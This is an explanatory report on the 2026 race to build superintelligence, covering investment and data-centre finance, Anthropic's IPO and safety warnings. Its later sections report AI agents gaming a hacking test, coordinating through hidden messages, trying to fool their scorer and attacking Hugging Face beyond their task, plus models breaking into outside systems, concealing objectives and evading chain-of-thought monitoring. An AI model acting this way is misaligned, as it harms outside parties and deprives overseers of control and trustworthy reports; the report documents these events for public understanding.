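# The race to superintelligence: investment, safety warnings and lobbying over regulation

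## Who is trying to build superintelligence, and what the race consists of

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A few companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and they and their suppliers are spending record sums on the effort. Many of these companies' leaders and researchers warn that such a system could escape human control.

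*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be more capable still, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "Powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he thought it likely to arrive if current trends held for another year or two.

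In Washington the word now has a second, much wider meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it includes a program that recommends films. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. In the industry, superintelligence (one word, no capitals) still means a system beyond human ability.

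*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers want so much of it because of *scaling laws*, measured patterns in which a model's general ability rises as developers use more compute. Amodei says there is more than a decade of evidence for them. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full form, in which a system would design and develop its own successor without human help. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

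### Who takes part

*Frontier developers* train the most capable models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta, SpaceXAI (a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive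 self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

*Hyperscalers* such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own very large data centres and rent out computing. They want tenants for their data centres and AI products to resell. They also want protection in case their own models fall behind, which *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) gives as the reason for their growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, the manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron sell to the whole field, so they profit from expansion whoever leads. Financial investors such as the Japanese group SoftBank, one of the largest, want their shares to rise in value.

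The US government has conflicting aims. It wants American companies to lead, access to their models for its own use, and some warning of dangers to national security. In June 2026 Trump signed an order letting federal officials vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Fortune (2026) reported. In February he had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

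Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, test what models can do and how trustworthy they are. They need access to the models, and developers usually control that access. Some campaign groups push for a halt to development, while others, with industry money, push for lighter rules. These groups have allies in office, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who in early December 2026 called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

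### Rivals that own and supply one another

These roles overlap heavily, and Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its ties before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company that morning and Google owned 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both rent Anthropic the chips it runs on, and Anthropic has committed to pay them a total of more than $230 billion over about a decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Their marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023 and roughly 44% between January and September 2026. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models also compete with Claude.

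Anthropic told investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and listed some of the risks. A cloud provider can see Anthropic's prices on its platform and might learn things about Anthropic's operations that help its own competing models. When chips are short, it might also put itself and other developers it has invested in ahead of Anthropic.

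The hyperscalers cannot order Anthropic to speed up or slow down, because their shares carry no vote. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. Any leverage Amazon and Google have probably comes from supplying chips and a sales channel.

Mostly the same companies finance OpenAI. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, along with computing agreements with Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to Pritchard (2026) in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, though later share sales have probably reduced that stake. In November, Microsoft and Nvidia both bought shares in Anthropic, so they and Amazon now finance both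 of the leading independent developers. Using Anthropic's prospectus and its partners' filings, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, which include SpaceX, even though a SpaceX subsidiary trains competing models.

The economist Dean Baker (2026) objects in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing came, directly or indirectly, from Amazon and Google. Baker sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising customer, but he worries about how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

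Because of its stake in Anthropic, Amazon gains whether its own Nova models or Claude comes out ahead, but it loses if customers stop wanting more AI. The companies that supply the compute therefore have a much stronger interest in the whole field growing quickly than in any particular developer coming first.

### How far AI has come, and how much of AI research AI does

By December 2026 the leading models act as *agents*. Given a goal, they work for hours at a time, writing and running code, checking the results and handing parts of the job to other agents. METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. For Anthropic's best model, that task length was four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview,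 a model from spring 2026, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure, and developers have released newer models since. Task length once doubled every seven months, but the doubling time had fallen to about four. In its first weeks of work on important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws. Amodei sees similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law.

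AI developers also produce software, so these gains feed back into AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and runs to May 2026. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

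Controlled tests say more than line counts. In one, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the comparison with the human is more informative than the number 52.)

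In a second experiment, a team of agents worked on an open problem in alignment, which is whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

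People are still better than models at choosing what to work on, although models can often improve on a researcher's bad choices. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

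All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, which graded some of it. But Anthropic also published the unflattering comparison, and in October it told investors, in a document that carries legal liability, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". AI seems to do most of the coding and much of the experimental work at one leading developer, but full recursive self-improvement does not seem to have begun.

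How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on the slowest part, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If nine tenths of the work became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

### What the race is for

The race consists of several competitions that reinforce each other. Developers compete to have the most capable model, and customers quickly switch to better models. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue still rose 45% in three months, largely to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's and others'. Revenue and the prospect of more attract capital, which buys the compute for the next model. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Anthropic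 followed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI is expected to list in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI also reportedly raised another $11 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Developers compete for the same researchers as well. If judgement about what to study is the thing AI still lacks, researchers who have it should become more valuable until AI acquires it.

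Governments are competing too. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who cite both statements, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Most of this is ordinary competition to sell a better product. A company that ships three months late loses some customers but can win them back with the next release, so a developer that fears its next model is dangerous can delay it and recover later. In a race to be first, the prize goes to whoever reaches some threshold before the others, and second place may be worth little. If being first decides everything, a developer is likely to see delaying a dangerous model as giving up.

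How much a lead matters depends largely on whether it compounds. The main reason to think it would is recursive self-improvement, in which the developer with the best AI researchers uses them to improve its AI fastest and so extends its lead. Some writers go further and argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. But bottlenecks such as chips and human review may slow the leader, and some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage soon after it appears. So far, the race looks more like ordinary competition. According to Parekh, Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026 but was struggling to match OpenAI's models within months.

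But companies act on what they expect. The two kinds of competition are hard to separate, because the coding model a developer sells also speeds up its own research. Anthropic writes that an effective slowdown would likely be good for the world, and that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

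On 26 October 2026 the same company told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company shared this concern. Less than four weeks later it raised $81.3 billion from these investors. How can investment and alarm keep rising together, often in the same company and here in the same prospectus?

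## How data centres are paid for and what the spending commits companies to

Most of the money in the race goes into data centres and the chips inside them. Totals for this *capital spending* (money spent on long-lived assets) differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different companies. They usually cover Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta, which builds mostly for its own products. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that these four spent $410 billion in 2025 and, in spring 2026, planned to spend $725 billion that year. By the end of October their forecasts added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures,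 except for Microsoft's spending for the quarter, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
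| All four | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to the same list. It expects the nine companies to spend a total of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If TrendForce measures the big four's spending the way those companies do, the other five account for a little over $200 billion of the 2026 figure. Fitzgerald thinks the big four alone will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

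None of these totals measures AI computing exactly. Amazon's includes warehouses, and only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending went into its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Rising prices also inflate the totals. When Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of that to higher prices for memory chips and other components. Microsoft has since lowered its forecast, most recently because other firms were late delivering capacity it had ordered.

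### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of funding is cash from a company's existing business. *Free cash flow* is what remains after capital spending. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies had a combined $62 billion left, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than their businesses generated. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chip systems for sale. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft had much stronger finances, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between it and rivals that increasingly have to raise money from investors.

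Companies can pay for data centres by selling bonds. Investors provide the money upfront, and the company pays them interest for a fixed number of years and then repays the original sum, whether or not the data centre has earned anything. By March 2026, capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was outpacing revenue and pushing them towards debt, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). By early June, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A ten-year bond can easily outlast the chips it pays for, so the company may still be paying interest on hardware it has already replaced.

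Leasing lets a company use a data centre that someone else has paid for. Typically, investors set up a separate company that borrows money, builds the site and repays its lenders from the tenant's rent. The lenders accept this because the tenant has promised to pay rent for years. The loan is on the separate company's balance sheet, not the tenant's, so this is called *off-balance-sheet* financing. Meta is using a version of it for projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It is putting up 20%, about $8.2 billion, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, was not sure whether even the 20% would appear in Meta's reported capital spending.

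A company that leases a data centre still has to pay the rent. Under US accounting rules, a long lease becomes a liability on the tenant's balance sheet when it begins, and until then the company only has to describe it in the notes to its accounts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. It had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, about four and a half times its capital spending for 2026. Capital spending alone therefore leaves out most of what Alphabet has promised to pay. AI developers use leases as well. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported lease of about $36 billion for chips that Anthropic would use but that would stay off its balance sheet.

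Suppliers also invest in their customers. When Anthropic went public in November, it privately sold another $26 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make, design or rent out chips. Some of this money can return to the investors as sales. For example, if Anthropic spends Nvidia's investment on computing from a cloud provider, the provider may use it to buy more Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's sales and the value of its Anthropic shares then both depend on how well Anthropic does.

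OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how large this circle can get. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. So OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it took in from all its customers, and investors must have covered the difference.

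Developers that do not yet earn enough to cover their costs raise money mostly by selling shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, which suits a company that is losing money, but they expect the company to become much more valuable. OpenAI attracted $122 billion of commitments in a private funding round in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round that May, at a valuation of $965 billion.

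### Anthropic's offering and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the range it had advertised (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale was bigger than SpaceX's in June, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Anthropic's sale grew from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion because the banks running it used their option to take more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the total, including the suppliers' $26 billion, was $119.5 billion.

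Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that, before the November proceeds, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised over its lifetime. Adding those proceeds gives roughly $250 billion, before fees and whatever it has spent since. Revenue grew from a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, when its adjusted operating margin was 11%. The prospectus also shows a loss of about $80 billion. Almost all of it is an accounting effect of notes that convert into shares, on which Anthropic had to record a loss as the shares became more valuable. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

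OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By December it planned to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also been trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than OpenAI's in all of 2025. The periods differ in a way that favours Anthropic, but Dina also reported in August that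 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's losses were widening.

Because OpenAI's filing is confidential, outsiders cannot yet compare what OpenAI and Anthropic tell investors about safety. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, out of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent part of Meta's filing. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

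Some of the warnings concern financial risks to investors. Anthropic wrote that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. It also said its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its measurements of alignment may become less reliable.

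It is hard to know how alarming this is. A company has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a risk it disclosed. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The break-ins are better evidence than the general warnings, since they are specific events that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to report.

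The prospectus also shows Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mills puts at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic misses certain payments, other creditors may be able to demand early repayment, and it could lose access to the computing it needs to earn more.

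The yearly bill is uncertain because the contracts run for different lengths of time. Even if Anthropic paid the $750 billion in equal amounts over ten years, it would owe $75 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue of $67 billion a year (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four). It would need to keep growing or keep raising money to pay for the commitments. Anthropic has already had the opposite problem of ordering too little computing.

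Some commitments are much looser than their totals suggest. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which could come to $45 billion. But according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX also has its own models to train, so it could end the deal to use the computing itself.

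### Does an expensive data centre force a company to hurry?

An invented example helps here. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a site, with $30 billion going on chips and $20 billion on buildings. S&P Global puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt of power, so this site would draw a little under two gigawatts. (One gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 American homes.)

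Accountants spread the price of an asset over its useful life. If the chips last five years, they cost $6 billion a year. Buildings that last twenty years cost $1 billion a year. Interest at 5% on the whole $50 billion adds $2.5 billion. The site costs $9.5 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion a quarter, before power and staff.

The annual cost depends most on how long the chips last. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, which would lower the cost to $8.5 billion. If better chips made these worthless after three years, the cost would rise to $13.5 billion.

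Delaying a new model by a quarter costs a company the difference between what the site would earn with the new model and what it earns with the old ones. The company owes the $2.4 billion for that quarter whether or not it releases the model, and the chips can serve customers with its existing models in the meantime. The $2.4 billion therefore doesn't by itself mean that the company has to rush.

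If the site would bring in $5 billion a quarter with the new model and $4 billion with the old ones, delaying the release by a quarter costs the company $1 billion, and it can still comfortably cover the site's $2.4 billion in fixed costs. If rivals have released something better and the old models bring in only $1.5 billion, the delay costs $3.5 billion. The company must also find another $0.9 billion to cover the fixed costs, just when investors can see it falling behind. Fixed costs therefore add to the pressure mainly when older models no longer earn enough to cover them, and the company may then be tempted to cut its testing short.

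Older models seem to have been selling well in late 2026. Hood told analysts in October that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, and S&P Global had found the same across the big three cloud companies in March. The best test is probably Anthropic's third quarter, when its revenue rose by 45% even though its models fell behind OpenAI's in practical quality. A company with spare chips can also rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX does with Anthropic.

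However, this evidence covers a period of shortage, and one weak quarter is a much milder test than a weak year. If the capacity that companies have ordered for 2027 ends the shortage, customers will find it easier to leave an ageing model. A company's older models should hold their value better if every developer delays at once than if it delays alone, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

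The chips a company has promised to pay for probably put it under more pressure than the ones it already has. Existing customers can keep today's data centres busy, but filling several times as much capacity requires new customers or new uses, which companies usually attract with a better model. Anthropic's share price depends on similar growth. Its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

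### The fall in AI shares and the argument over returns

Investors started to lose patience in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and profit were below analysts' forecasts. Growth in its search business had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter, and some investors feared that AI was taking customers from search. Amazon also missed forecasts, and its shares fell about 7%. Microsoft beat expectations, and its shares rose about 4%.

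A much broader fall followed on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% in a day and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investors worried about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Chip makers fared worst. An index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November close, based on figures in Xinhua's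 *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

These stated causes all concern money and politics rather than the danger of the technology, although Anthropic had published its warnings only ten days before the November fall. Investors were lukewarm about OpenAI that autumn, but they did not turn against AI companies in general. Two weeks after the fall, they paid more for Anthropic's shares than it had originally asked.

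People who think the spending is justified point to sales. "The bear thesis is garbage," Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said in the spring, citing the growth in revenue. By then Google's cloud customers had signed contracts for $460 billion of future services, nearly twice as much as a quarter earlier. In the third quarter revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business, AWS, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Cloud companies report that customers who use AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing.

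Sceptics reply that sales do not show that the investment is earning a return. S&P Global wrote in March that analysts could not yet connect the investment to appreciable returns. Some of the companies' own evidence is thin. Jassy noted that shoppers who use Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but people who already plan to buy something may be more likely to use it. Meta has the hardest case to make, because it has no large cloud business through which to rent out its chips. The investment manager Dec Mullarkey said investors feared that its "money machine" was turning into a "capital-intensive incinerator". Meta responds that its Muse models will become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

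A rough calculation shows how much growth the spending requires. In the invented example, the site costs 19% of its purchase price every year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, so at the same rate that spending would add about $112 billion to their annual costs, before power and staff. Their cloud businesses had combined revenue of $92 billion in the first quarter, or $369 billion at an annual rate. Growth of 40% would add $148 billion a year, enough to cover the new costs and leave $36 billion for power, staff and everything else. If revenue grows by only 25%, the extra $92 billion doesn't cover the new costs, even before power and staff. This calculation somewhat overstates the growth the companies need, because part of their capital spending has nothing to do with the cloud. All three plan to spend more in 2027, so revenue would have to rise by a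 larger amount each year to keep up.

The spending can pay for itself at the growth rates of late 2026, but it leaves little room for a slowdown. How long that growth can last depends on who the customers are. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 counted as demand for cloud computing, but much of the money came from OpenAI's investors and would have stopped if they had stopped investing. Sales to businesses that pay out of their own earnings are much more reliable. Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that such sales are now large, though its customers can also cut back long before its computing contracts end.

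## What the warnings say, and why people who give them keep investing

People who warn about advanced AI make at least three separate claims. One is that AI systems could escape human control, and another is that people will misuse them, for example to break into computer networks or design biological weapons. A third, which company leaders pressed hard in 2026, is that developers are improving their models faster than anyone can learn to check them. A developer can accept this third claim and still believe its current models are safe, and slowing development would directly address the problem of speed.

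Company heads now make all three claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks. He changed his mind about slowing down partly because he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI now helping to build the next generation of AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist gave a more technical warning that month. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that a model gains nothing by disguising it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models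 now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

### Open letters and expert assessments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter did not produce a pause. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that said AI posed a risk of extinction but did not ask them to stop any work.

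The Future of Life Institute's next letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), went much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its 71,390 signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* notes that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The number of signatures shows that the worry is widespread, but not how great the danger is.

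Official assessments have been more cautious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have enough access to do harm. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the ability. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and agents lost track of long tasks. The report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the models behind the incidents of summer 2026.

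For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. These two risks tied for the highest expected severity.

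In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than half of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. The percentages therefore cover much more than extinction. They are averages of personal judgements, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its risks. When the experts assumed pragmatic precautions were in place, five risks stayed above 10%. Competitive dynamics was not one of them, so the panel seems to have thought racing is easier to fix than dangerous capabilities.

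### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

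OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. To measure what the models could do, it had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products.

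Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, so they set out to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway to help the group. OpenAI's version of the scorer in fact checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks without the attack.

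The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took login credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and hacked four other outside services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

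OpenAI was very late to notice its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant.

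This was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs six days later. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer. But the agents did tend to break rules they understood, and they found the access they needed to do harm. They also kept a complicated attack going for days by dividing up the work, so the February report's judgement about long tasks looks out of date. They probably still lacked the ability to keep their access once people tried to remove them.

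The investigation had limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had proposed. OpenAI set the dates and could redact the published report, though the investigators say they flagged any important redaction. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To get through more than a thousand long transcripts in six days on site, they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents also ran on. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

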